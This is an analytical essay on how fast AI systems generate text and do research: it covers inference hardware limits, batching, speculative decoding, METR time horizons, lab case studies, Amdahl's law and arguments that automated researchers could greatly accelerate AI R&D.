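Sixteen times as many chips make the model only nine times faster, because adding chips reduces the time spent reading from memory but not the time spent waiting to combine results across chips. With 128 chips, this waiting takes up about 40% of the time. Even if memory were infinitely fast, it would keep the model below 1,800 tokens per second. Faster ways of combining results are therefore as important as faster memory, and *SiFAR* describes one that avoids the usual synchronisation between chips.

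The formula describes ideal hardware and omits software delays. Artificial Analysis measured Hermes 4 405B, a model of the same size, at 41 tokens per second, less than half the speed Davies and colleagues calculate for even eight chips. Better software can close some of this gap. The vLLM team reports 230 tokens per second per user for DeepSeek V3.2, more than four times what most companies offering the model achieve, though the team is describing its own product.

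### Many users or one fast one

The idle arithmetic units make it cheap to serve many users at once. In a method called batching, a chip fetches a weight and uses it on the next token of every user's text before moving on to the next weight. Each extra user adds some arithmetic and some reading from memory, because the chip must read stored intermediate results for that user's text to produce each new token. For Llama 3 405B, these results take up 15.75 gigabytes per user when the text is 64,000 tokens long.

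Davies and colleagues show that serving one user as fast as possible greatly reduces the total output of AI chips. When 128 chips write for one user, they produce at most 776 tokens per second. When the same chips serve as many users as their memory can hold, each with a fairly short text, they produce 337,000 tokens per second in total, enough to give about 12,000 users 28 tokens per second each. Each token therefore takes more than 400 times as much chip time when the chips serve only one user.

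Most of that cost comes from running only one copy at a time, however, and running a moderate batch slows each copy only a little. With texts of 4,000 tokens, each user adds about 1 gigabyte of data, so the chips have to read about 505 gigabytes per step for 100 users instead of 405 for one. By the formula above, each of the 100 users would get about 640 tokens per second, compared with 740 for a single user. An AI company that wanted a hundred fast copies for its own research could therefore run all of them at close to the top speed.

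Companies that sell to the public have less reason to pay for speed. According to *Human-Less LLM Serving*, interactive services typically aim for 50 to 100 milliseconds per token, or 10 to 20 tokens per second. That is 450 to 900 words per minute, two to four times as fast as their customers can read. If nobody is waiting for the output, an owner who cares mainly about cost can make the batches even larger, which slows every copy. The speeds that the public sees are therefore partly a commercial choice, and they may be well below what a developer could reach if it paid for more speed.

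### Drafting ahead and faster memory

The spare arithmetic capacity can also speed up a single chain of text. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, just as it processes part of a prompt. It accepts the draft up to the first token that fails the check and replaces that token with one of its own. The quality of the text doesn't suffer, because the large model accepts or generates every token.

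Suppose the draft is four tokens long, and each token has an 80% chance of being right if the ones before it were. On average, a pass then produces 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4 tokens instead of one. The real gain is smaller because drafting takes time, and the small model guesses wrong more often when the text is hard to predict. Drafting also helps less when a large batch already keeps the arithmetic units busy. DeepSeek V4 Pro comes with an optional module for speculative decoding.

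Specialised chips avoid slow memory by putting faster memory on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic units. In one design Davies and colleagues consider, memory delivers 117 terabytes per second, about 30 times as much as in an ordinary AI chip, but each chip holds only 512 megabytes, so storing Llama 3 405B would take about 800 chips. Davies and colleagues conclude that ordinary memory produces more tokens for the money. They work for Nvidia, which sells chips with ordinary memory, but the number of chips needed makes the conclusion plausible.

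Some companies already sell very fast AI services. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, says he demonstrated Llama 3.1 70B running at 2,000 tokens per second in October 2024 on chips from Cerebras, which makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer. In February 2026 OpenAI claimed 1,000 tokens per second for a new coding model. Willison found the model interesting for its speed rather than its quality. Anthropic also offers a fast mode for Claude. OpenAI's figure is its own, but Artificial Analysis' measurements of Celeris-1 and Mercury 2.5 confirm that speeds above 1,000 tokens per second are available.

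Making models much faster will be hard with present methods. Davies and colleagues estimate that with faster memory, Llama 3 405B could write between 1,500 and 2,800 tokens per second while working with a long text. They think exceeding 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter texts or new algorithms that produce more tokens at once. At 10,000 tokens per second, a model would write 450,000 words per minute, about 1,900 times as fast as people read.

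### Fast writing and fast solving

Many models now reason at length in hidden text before they answer, which slows the answer. A model that writes 50 tokens per second produces about 2,250 words per minute. If it writes about 30 tokens of hidden reasoning for each token of its answer, the answer averages about 75 words per minute, which is slower than a person speaks.

Measured delays suggest that some models reason even more than this. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 at its maximum reasoning setting takes 627 seconds to begin its answer and about five more to finish it. At 94 tokens per second, it can write about 500 tokens, or 375 words, in five seconds. If it reasons at the same speed as it writes, it produces about 59,000 tokens before it starts to answer, more than 100 for each token the user sees. The table covers the model's other reasoning settings.

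| Claude Opus 5.5 setting | Intelligence Index score | Seconds until the answer is finished | Answer's words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35 | 17 | about 1,300 |
| Medium | 48 | 29 | about 770 |
| High | 52 | 54 | about 420 |
| Extra high | 57 | 152 | about 150 |
| Maximum | 59 | 633 | about 36 |

At the maximum setting, the answer comes out more slowly than the average person types. More reasoning gives better results, but each further improvement takes longer. Going from low to medium adds 13 points and 12 seconds, while the last step adds two points and eight minutes. The timings appear to come from a standard request rather than from the tasks in the index, so they only roughly indicate how long the model would need for work of each quality.

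Models also differ in how long they take to reach a given score. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 58 in 23 seconds at its medium setting, nearly matching Opus 5.5's best score in a small fraction of the time.

A model that writes faster can take longer to do equally good work. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from Anthropic, writes 235 tokens per second at its maximum setting, three times as fast as Opus 5.5 at its low setting. They score almost the same, 36 and 35, but Haiku needs so much more reasoning that it takes 282 seconds to finish its answer, while Opus takes 17.

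A developer who wants quicker answers can use a smaller model or have the model reason less, but the answers will usually be worse. To get equally good answers sooner from the same model, the developer has to improve how it runs, for example by giving each copy more hardware, which is expensive, or by drafting ahead.

Words per minute is also a poor measure of how quickly people solve problems. A model that takes ten and a half minutes to deliver a 375-word answer is slower than a typist. But if the question is hard, an expert might need a day to work out the answer and write it down, so the model would be far faster than the expert.

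## How could a system do weeks of a team's research in minutes?

To finish a month of a research team's work in ten minutes, an AI system would have to work about a thousand times faster than the team. On the real projects that companies and scientists have described, AI systems have worked at roughly ten times human speed, or about 80 times by the most generous estimate.

The best-known version of the claim involves a much larger speedup. In his 2016 talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris imagines a machine no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. He argues that electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so the machine should think about a million times faster than the people who built it. It would do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work every week. Harris asks how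 people could understand such a mind, let alone constrain it.

Harris's multiplication is right. A million weeks is about 19,200 years, which he rounds up, and the machine would be thinking around the clock for all of them. Its 168 million hours of thinking equal 84,000 years of full-time work by a whole team, because Harris compares the machine to a team and not to one person.

Harris's assumptions are much weaker than his arithmetic. He infers the speed of thought from the speed of circuits, although a chip may need tens of millions of clock pulses to produce one token. He also assumes that all of the work speeds up along with the thinking, so the machine never waits for an experiment, and that the thinking stays useful for 20,000 years. A human team cut off from new evidence for even a century would probably start to repeat itself or build on its own mistakes, and Harris gives no reason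 to expect better from a machine of the same ability. Davey (2016) repeats the figures of a million and 20,000 years without questioning either in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, an article for the Future of Life Institute.

Harris's wider argument doesn't depend on the million-fold speedup. Its three premises are that intelligence is information processing, that people will keep improving their machines, and that human minds are nowhere near the upper limit of intelligence. Harris uses speed to show that a machine could outpace people without being any smarter. A much smaller speedup would be enough for that, since at 1,000 times human speed a machine would still do 19 years of thinking in a week.

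At a million times human speed, a team's working month would take about half a second. Doing the same work in minutes would need far less speed, and we can work out what it would require.

### A month of work by ten people

Suppose ten researchers spend four 40-hour weeks on a project. (The newsletter Understanding AI counts a month in the same way when it discusses how long a task an AI can do.) Together they put in 1,600 person-hours, but they work side by side, so the project takes 160 working hours from start to finish. Now replace each researcher with one copy of an AI model that does equally good work. To finish in ten minutes, or a sixth of an hour, the copies need a speed multiplier of

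160 hours ÷ 1/6 hour = 960.

At 50 times human speed, the figure in *AI 2027*, the ten copies need 160 ÷ 50 = 3.2 hours. If they started at nine in the morning, they would finish soon after noon, while the human team would need four weeks.

The owner could try to cut the time from 3.2 hours to ten minutes by running more copies. If the work divided perfectly, this would take 19.2 times as many copies, or 192. Research doesn't divide perfectly, because people who share a project duplicate each other's work, spend time explaining things and wait for each other's results. Economists often describe this parallelisation penalty with a power law, in which the output of N workers is proportional to N raised to some exponent between 0 and 1.

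An exponent of 1 means no loss at all. An exponent of 0.4 is about the harshest that people use in discussions of AI research. With that exponent, doubling the number of workers raises output by only 32%, because 2^0.4 is about 1.32. To get 19.2 times the output, the owner needs

19.2^(1/0.4) = 19.2^2.5 ≈ 1,615 times as many copies,

which is about 16,000 copies instead of ten. The table gives the same calculation for other speeds.

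| Speed multiplier | Time for ten copies | Copies needed to finish in ten minutes, no penalty | Copies needed, exponent of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 hours | 960 | about 900,000 |
| 50 | 3.2 hours | 192 | about 16,000 |
| 100 | 1.6 hours | 96 | about 2,900 |
| 200 | 48 minutes | 48 | about 500 |
| 960 | 10 minutes | 10 | 10 |

Under this penalty, making copies faster helps far more than adding copies. Doubling each copy's speed cuts the number of copies needed by a factor of 5.7. Adding copies is also wasteful. In ten minutes, 16,000 copies at 50 times human speed do about 135,000 hours of thinking to complete a project that took people 1,600 hours. The owner therefore pays for 84 times as much thinking to save three hours. The company in *AI 2027* has 300,000 copies, enough for 18 such projects at once.

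Nobody knows the right exponent for AI. The value of 0.4 seems to come from studies of human software teams, and copies of a model may coordinate better than people because they can share everything they have worked out without meetings. But copies of one model also tend to think alike, so a thousand groups of them might repeat the same few ideas and produce fewer different ones than a thousand human groups would.

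The power law also has to break down at some point, because some steps in a project depend on earlier ones. In ten minutes, a copy running at 50 times human speed can do 500 minutes of human thinking, or a little over eight hours. If a project contains a chain of dependent steps that would take a person longer than that, adding copies can't get it done in ten minutes. A month of research almost certainly contains one, since people use what they learn in the first week to decide what to do in the second. The figure of 16,000 therefore applies only to a project that divides unusually well, like METR's thousand separate maths problems. For most research, a system would need both many copies and high speed at each step to do a month's work in minutes.

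All these figures also depend on the copies never waiting for an experiment and on their work being as good as the team's. Researchers have tried to measure whether AI systems can do such work at all.

### How long a task can AI systems complete?

The usual measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a person if a model can complete it 50% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that this rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that.

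METR published an update with longer tasks in November 2026. Relying on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which is slower than the 89 days METR (2026) calculated in January for models since 2024 but faster than the 131 days it calculated for models since 2023.

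If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from 40 hours to 160 in about seven months. A single copy would then have a 50% chance of completing one researcher's share of the month-long project. If the project needs all ten shares and each copy succeeds or fails independently, ten copies would complete it only about once in a thousand attempts. Copies that check one another's work and try again could do much better, but a one-month horizon doesn't by itself mean that a group of copies can do what a team does in a month.

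The measurements are also uncertain. Understanding AI reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Longer horizons are even harder to measure, because few people will spend weeks on a test task so that METR can time them. The human times for the new tasks in the November update are estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR acknowledges the difficulty in the full title of its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

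Equal multiples of the time horizon may also not be equally hard to achieve. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, so every tenfold increase counts as the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. He found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rises roughly as METR assumes outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The easier early growth is no reason to expect a slowdown now, because the leading models' horizons passed 30 minutes some time ago.

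A more serious problem for the month-long project is that METR's tasks differ from the work of a research team. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin reviews the differences that METR itself lists. A program can score every task automatically, which rules out most open-ended work. Few of the tasks penalize mistakes or require using a scarce resource sparingly, and none involves working with other agents, as ten copies on a shared project would have to. Witkin is right that a horizon measured on self-contained tasks doesn't apply to a whole project, and METR also reports that models do worse when graders judge the work as a whole. But he goes too far in concluding that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, since models now complete long tasks that earlier models could not, and such tasks are part of what researchers do.

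OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work give a much shorter horizon. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the company's coding agents complete 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. An agent's success rate therefore falls below 50% at a task length of about half a working day or less, compared with about a week on METR's tasks.

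In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data of this kind from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. He thinks tests that a machine can score favour tidy tasks over the messy ones that make up real work, and he finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. The trend in OpenAI's figures is hard to interpret because, as the company warns, researchers may have given the agents different work as the models improved. If the tasks got harder, the figures would understate the progress. OpenAI's success rates are still the better guide to whether copies could take over a month of research, since they come from work that researchers actually needed done.

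Success rates also vary a lot with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a model's training and 72% of technical questions, but only 29% of jobs that involved building environments to train and test models, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run them. A month-long project would probably include all of these, and the copies would get stuck on the parts they do badly.

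Even a reliable time horizon would not show how much faster the research goes. METR says that would require measuring how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its output and writing code themselves. These measurements would need detailed logs or screen recordings, which are much harder to get than test scores. For now, the best evidence on speed comes from individual projects for which someone has reported both how long the AI took and how long people would have needed.

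### How fast AI systems have done real work

Anthropic's most quoted result measures how much a model can speed up a program, which is easy to mistake for how fast the model does research. Whenever the company releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible without failing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

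The figure of 52 describes how fast the finished program runs, not how fast Claude works. Anthropic doesn't say how long Claude worked, so no one can calculate a speed multiplier for Claude from the result. The company also warns that the figure depends on how much room for improvement the original program left, and that it is not a real-world gain in training speed. The result is still good evidence that Claude has become better than a skilled person at one well-defined part of research.

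Another case from Anthropic comes closer to a timing. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tried one setting after another until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally take two to three days. With eight-hour days, Claude was 8 to 12 times faster. Each step depended on what the previous test had ruled out, so this is a fair example of serial speed on a real problem. But Anthropic chose the case to show what its product can do, and nobody timed a person on the same fault.

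In April 2026 Claude also made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. If Claude worked day and night for the whole of April, it took 720 hours to do what would have taken a person about 8,000, a multiplier of 11. The multiplier would be higher if the work took less than a month. But many copies can make separate fixes in parallel, so the result may reflect the number of copies more than the speed of each one. The four-year estimate is also for work that, according to Anthropic, nobody would have done without AI.

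Anthropic has also let agents run a research project from start to finish. The question was roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured success by how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed their own hypotheses and shared their findings, closed 97% of it in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

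The agents got a much better result than the two researchers, but they weren't quicker. Two people working for a week put in about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. Ten agents running at once would have needed 80 hours each, or more than three days. No one knows how long the two researchers would have taken to reach 97%, or whether they would have reached it. Anthropic adds that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and that the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

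The boldest such claim is about Kosmos, a system that analyses data and reads scientific papers for up to 12 hours at a time. Mitchener and colleagues (2025), who built it, report that scientists who worked with them judged an average full run to be worth six months of their own research time. Six months is about 1,000 working hours, so a 12-hour run would be about 80 times as fast. That is the speed of a group, since a run involves around 200 separate agent sessions, many of them in parallel. The collaborators made the six-month estimate by looking back at a finished report, which is a weak way to measure how long they would have taken to produce it. Independent scientists found about 79% of the statements in the reports accurate, and a reader who had to find the inaccurate ones would lose some of the time saved.

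| Work | AI's time | Human time | Who made the comparison | Rough multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause of crashing jobs | about 2 hours | 2 to 3 days | Anthropic | 8 to 12 |
| 800 fixes | at most a month | 4 years | Engineer in charge | 11 or more |
| Research on weak supervisors | 800 agent-hours | about 80 person-hours, for a worse result | Anthropic | Unknown |
| Speeding up training code | Not given | 4 to 8 hours for a fourfold gain | Anthropic | Unknown |
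| One run of Kosmos | up to 12 hours | 6 months | Collaborating scientists | about 80 |

None of these speeds comes near the 960 times human speed that ten copies would need to finish the month-long project in ten minutes. At the speed claimed for Kosmos, the 160 hours would shrink to about two. At ten times human speed, which the crashing jobs support better, they would shrink to 16 hours, and a system given ten minutes would do an hour and 40 minutes' worth of work. AI systems can do days of some kinds of work in hours, but no case here shows one doing weeks of a team's research in minutes.

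All of the comparisons are also retrospective, and most come from companies or researchers describing their own system. A proper test would give the same research task to people and to AI systems and time both. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend randomised trials of human and AI researchers, but acknowledge that these take far more effort than the usual tests. They also point out that existing benchmarks concentrate on software engineering and largely leave out coming up with research ideas and deciding which to pursue.

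### Whether the result is good enough

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested the quality of AI research by giving agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and asking the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with an OpenAI model, and the outcome was similar.

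Two projects are too few to give a failure rate, and newer models may do better. But the judges knew the questions better than anyone, so their verdict is more informative than an automatic test. If they would not accept the work, the agents did not complete the task, whether they took a day or ten minutes. A team that received such a paper would have to find and redo the faulty parts, and the comparison should include that time.

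METR's November update found a similar weakness in tasks that depend on judgement. One task was to design a new test for AI models, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks are harder to train for because a computer can check whether a program works but not whether a research direction is worth pursuing.

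In *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic employee describes much the same division of labour, in which people have the ideas and the models can implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. The company also tested the models' judgement on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. In 64% of these cases, another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's. But on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A system that took over the whole project would have to make all these choices itself. At 50 times human speed, it could do a working week's worth of research based on a wrong choice in 48 minutes.

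### What laboratories gain in practice

AI companies are the most likely to come close to this speed, because their researchers have the best models and the most computing power. At OpenAI, agents now do 5.7 working days of labour per researcher per day, up from half a day, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. The company counts eight hours of continuous running as one working day. More than two-thirds of its researchers run at least four agents at once, and over a tenth run at least 16. If an agent's day were worth a person's, each researcher, with their agents, would be doing the work of nearly seven people.

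Researchers seem to value the agents at much less than that. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's members or 30% of its computing power. This implies that a team of ten would be about as happy with six people and the agents as with ten people and no agents. If output rises in proportion to the number of people, the agents multiply it by 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7. With the harsh exponent of 0.4, losing four of the ten people reduces output by less than a fifth, so the agents would multiply it by only about 1.2. This is a rough inference from a hypothetical question, but it suggests that an agent's working day is worth far less than a researcher's.

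Staff at Anthropic give much higher estimates of their own productivity gains. In a March 2026 poll, the median estimate was about 4 times as much output as without AI. By October, users of the company's best internal model estimated about 12 times as much on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR, which spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research, regards these polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort and one person's gain does not produce an equal gain for the company.

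METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Outsiders can't check this properly because, before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

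At twice the old rate, the company makes four weeks of progress in two. People there still direct the research and use the models mainly as assistants, so this rate doesn't limit what copies of a model working by themselves might one day achieve. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

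## How much of research can a faster mind speed up?

A faster mind shortens only the thinking in a research project. The ten AI copies in the last section could finish a team's 160-hour project in ten minutes only if they never had to wait. If 16 of those hours were spent waiting for experiments, the project would take at least 16 hours, however fast the copies could think.

### Amdahl's law

The general rule comes from Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who in 1967 was arguing about how much a machine gains from extra processors. Suppose a job takes one unit of time. A share p of it can run k times faster, and the remaining 1 − p cannot. The fast part then takes p/k, the slow part still takes 1 − p, and the whole job runs

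1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times faster than before. If thinking makes up nine-tenths of the work (p = 0.9), a mind 50 times faster than a person's speeds up the job by 1 / (0.1 + 0.018) ≈ 8.5 times. A mind a million times faster speeds it up by just under 10 times. That mind thinks 20,000 times faster than the other one, yet it finishes only 15% sooner.

| Share of the work that speeds up | Thinking 10 times faster | 50 times faster | 1,000 times faster | A million times faster |
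|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 34 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 48 | 500 | about 1,000 |

Once thinking is fast, speeding up a larger share of the work helps more than making thinking even faster. At 50 times human speed, raising the share from 90% to 99% roughly quadruples the overall speedup. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates these two kinds of improvement in a model of AI research. More efficient AI gets more research effort out of the same chips, which works like a higher k. More capable AI shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, which works like a higher p.

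Amdahl's law treats the slow part as fixed, but in research it may not be. A mind with more time to think between experiments might design better ones and need half as many. With p = 0.9 and k = 50, the gain would then be 1 / (0.05 + 0.018) ≈ 15 instead of 8.5. Much of the disagreement about fast minds is about how far extra thinking can reduce the time spent waiting for experiments.

### What a fast mind waits for

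Human cells in a dish take roughly a day to divide, however quickly someone plans the next test. A clinical trial has to follow patients until the drug has had time to help or harm them. Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips weeks or months. Equipment has to be delivered, and regulators still take their usual time to approve requests. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) gives the extreme case of an AI that designs a perfect drug in seconds, but the trials still take years. If developing a drug took ten years and trials took up six of them, an AI that did the rest instantly would make the whole process only 1.7 times faster.

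In 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, responded to predictions that a superhuman AI would soon cure ageing. He gave the name "thinkism" to the belief that enough intelligence can solve such problems by thought alone. Kelly argued that no mind could work out how the body ages just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because doing so also requires a great many experiments, which take calendar time. He didn't think simulations would avoid this delay, because a simulation runs faster than the real thing only by leaving something out.

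Kelly's objection works well against Harris's imagined machine, which never has to wait for an experiment, but it is less useful for judging a system that thinks fast and also runs experiments.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei considers that kind of system and asks what limits the returns to intelligence. He lists the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, problems too complex for any mind to predict, the constraints that people impose, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for instance, already have more theories than their accelerators can test, so cleverer physicists wouldn't help much. Amodei thinks these limits matter most in the short run. Over time, a capable system could get round some of them, perhaps by learning from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. He guesses that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. That is roughly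 a tenfold speedup, from systems he expects to work 10 to 100 times faster than people.

Waiting for results also slows research less when many experiments can run at the same time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the possibility that new technology always arrives a few years after the extra research effort that produces it. Such a lag would delay a burst of progress but not prevent it, because more projects could be finished each year even if each one took just as long. This benefit is smaller when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

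### From code written to software released

Software development shows what can happen when only part of a process speeds up. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, before and after they adopted AI tools. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI now may be using it privately.

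The three kinds of tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. Developers who had adopted all three wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and recorded batches of changes 180% more often. But they worked on only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that people can install.

Comparing 180% with 30% exaggerates the drop a little. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for the agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software. Excluding those agents, coding activity rose by 140%, still far more than 30%.

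Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of the bottleneck. If writing code made up a quarter of the work and became instant, software releases would rise by about a third. The rest of the work includes testing a program and reviewing changes, which people still largely did at human speed.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them, and the data can't show which.

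The study is good evidence that much faster coding doesn't produce correspondingly more finished software. It is weaker evidence about research because it leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. Research code often only needs to work well enough for one experiment, and nobody has to polish it for customers.

### Do insights have to come from people?

Liang's model puts the bottleneck in human judgement. It treats a task as a series of E decisions. An AI agent can make the routine decisions from what it already knows, but a fraction ν (the Greek letter nu) are novel, and for those a person has to specify the right outcome. The person also has to divide up the work, check it and correct mistakes, and Liang assumes that this effort grows in proportion to the size of the task. If c is the amount of such effort per decision, total human effort is

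H = (ν + c) × E.

In Liang's model, a task twice as long needs twice as much human effort, however good the agent is. In the simulations, a better agent cut the effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but total effort still grew in proportion to the task's length. The paper acknowledges that Liang built this proportionality into the model, so the simulations don't test whether real work behaves this way.

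In science, Liang's novel decisions are the slow share in Amdahl's law. If 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% consists of insights that depend on one another, adding AI agents can speed up science at most tenfold. Liang uses this to explain why Amodei expects a century of biology to take five to ten years rather than five to ten months. But Liang doesn't measure the 90%, and Amodei's own explanation also relies on slow experiments and institutions.

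The model depends on the assumptions that insights come one after another and that people have to supply them. The first assumption is plausible, because researchers can't pursue the question a result raises until they have the result. But a faster mind can complete a series of dependent steps sooner. Liang accepts this, and writes that an AI thinking 100 times faster than a researcher could fit a year of insights into a few days. The tenfold limit therefore applies to a fast mind only if people have to supply the insights.

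Suppose AI does the routine 90% of the work 50 times faster than people. If people supply the insights at their usual pace, the whole runs 8.5 times faster. If the AI supplies them too, but is so bad at it that it is only five times faster than people, the whole runs 1 / (0.018 + 0.02) ≈ 26 times faster. (Both figures leave out any waiting for experiments.)

For now, the evidence gives Liang's assumption some support. In Anthropic's test of research judgement, models seldom improved on a researcher's good choices. Liang also cites a METR trial from 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own projects when they used AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. Liang attributes the slowdown to the novelty of the tasks, but gives no independent measure of how novel they were. The tools have also improved a great deal since then.

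Liang expects the model to fail first if AI systems learn to improve during a task, so that decisions that were new at the start become routine by the end. Human effort would then grow much more slowly than the task.

### Three imaginary companies

Greenblatt and Lifland (a co-author of *AI 2027*) argue in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* that fast minds would greatly speed up AI research, even if the supply of chips stayed the same. They ask readers to compare three companies, all looking for better algorithms, which get more ability from the same computing power.

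| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company's after rapid hiring | All as good as the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

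AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers, each of whom does 50 years of human thinking in a calendar year. The company's chips run no faster than before, so for each year of thinking, the AI researchers get only as much computing from 10 million chips as human researchers would get from 200,000. The AI researchers gain about a factor of three by working round the clock, so their speed while working is well below 50 times a person's.

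SlowCorp has a fiftieth of NormalCorp's time, a fifth of its staff and none of its best people. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match all of SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of its year, or about five weeks. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar, with an even larger increase in staff, so they expect AutomatedCorp to make progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp. Their best guess is about 20 times, which would fit a year of progress in algorithms into 18 days.

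The argument is aimed at people who believe that SlowCorp would get very little done but that AutomatedCorp would do only slightly better than NormalCorp. To hold both views, they need a reason to think that extra labour stops being useful at about the level today's companies have reached. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that such a reason exists. They imagine aliens who have as many chips as we do, but who think 50 times slower and have weaker researchers. The aliens might conclude that faster minds would be wasted without more chips. But if they sped up, their companies would be roughly like human ones, which we expect to do far better than the slow alien companies. We could be making the same mistake about AutomatedCorp.

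The guess of a 20-fold gain already allows for large losses, since AutomatedCorp has 50 times the thinking time and 50 times the staff, or 2,500 times as many researcher-years. Greenblatt and Lifland also tried to allow for the parallelisation penalty by making SlowCorp's staff only five times smaller than NormalCorp's. Even so, under Amdahl's law, a 20-fold gain is possible only if no more than 5% of the work stays at its old pace. One commenter thought a factor of ten more likely, because many research groups working in parallel might keep finding the same few insights.

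Other commenters on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objected to the chip counts. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, against 2,500 at NormalCorp and one at AutomatedCorp. One critic asked what anyone would do with so many chips in a week, when an ordinary training run for a leading model takes longer. Greenblatt and Lifland had told readers to ignore such difficulties, and a reply suggested imagining that SlowCorp has 10 million chips that each run 50 times faster.

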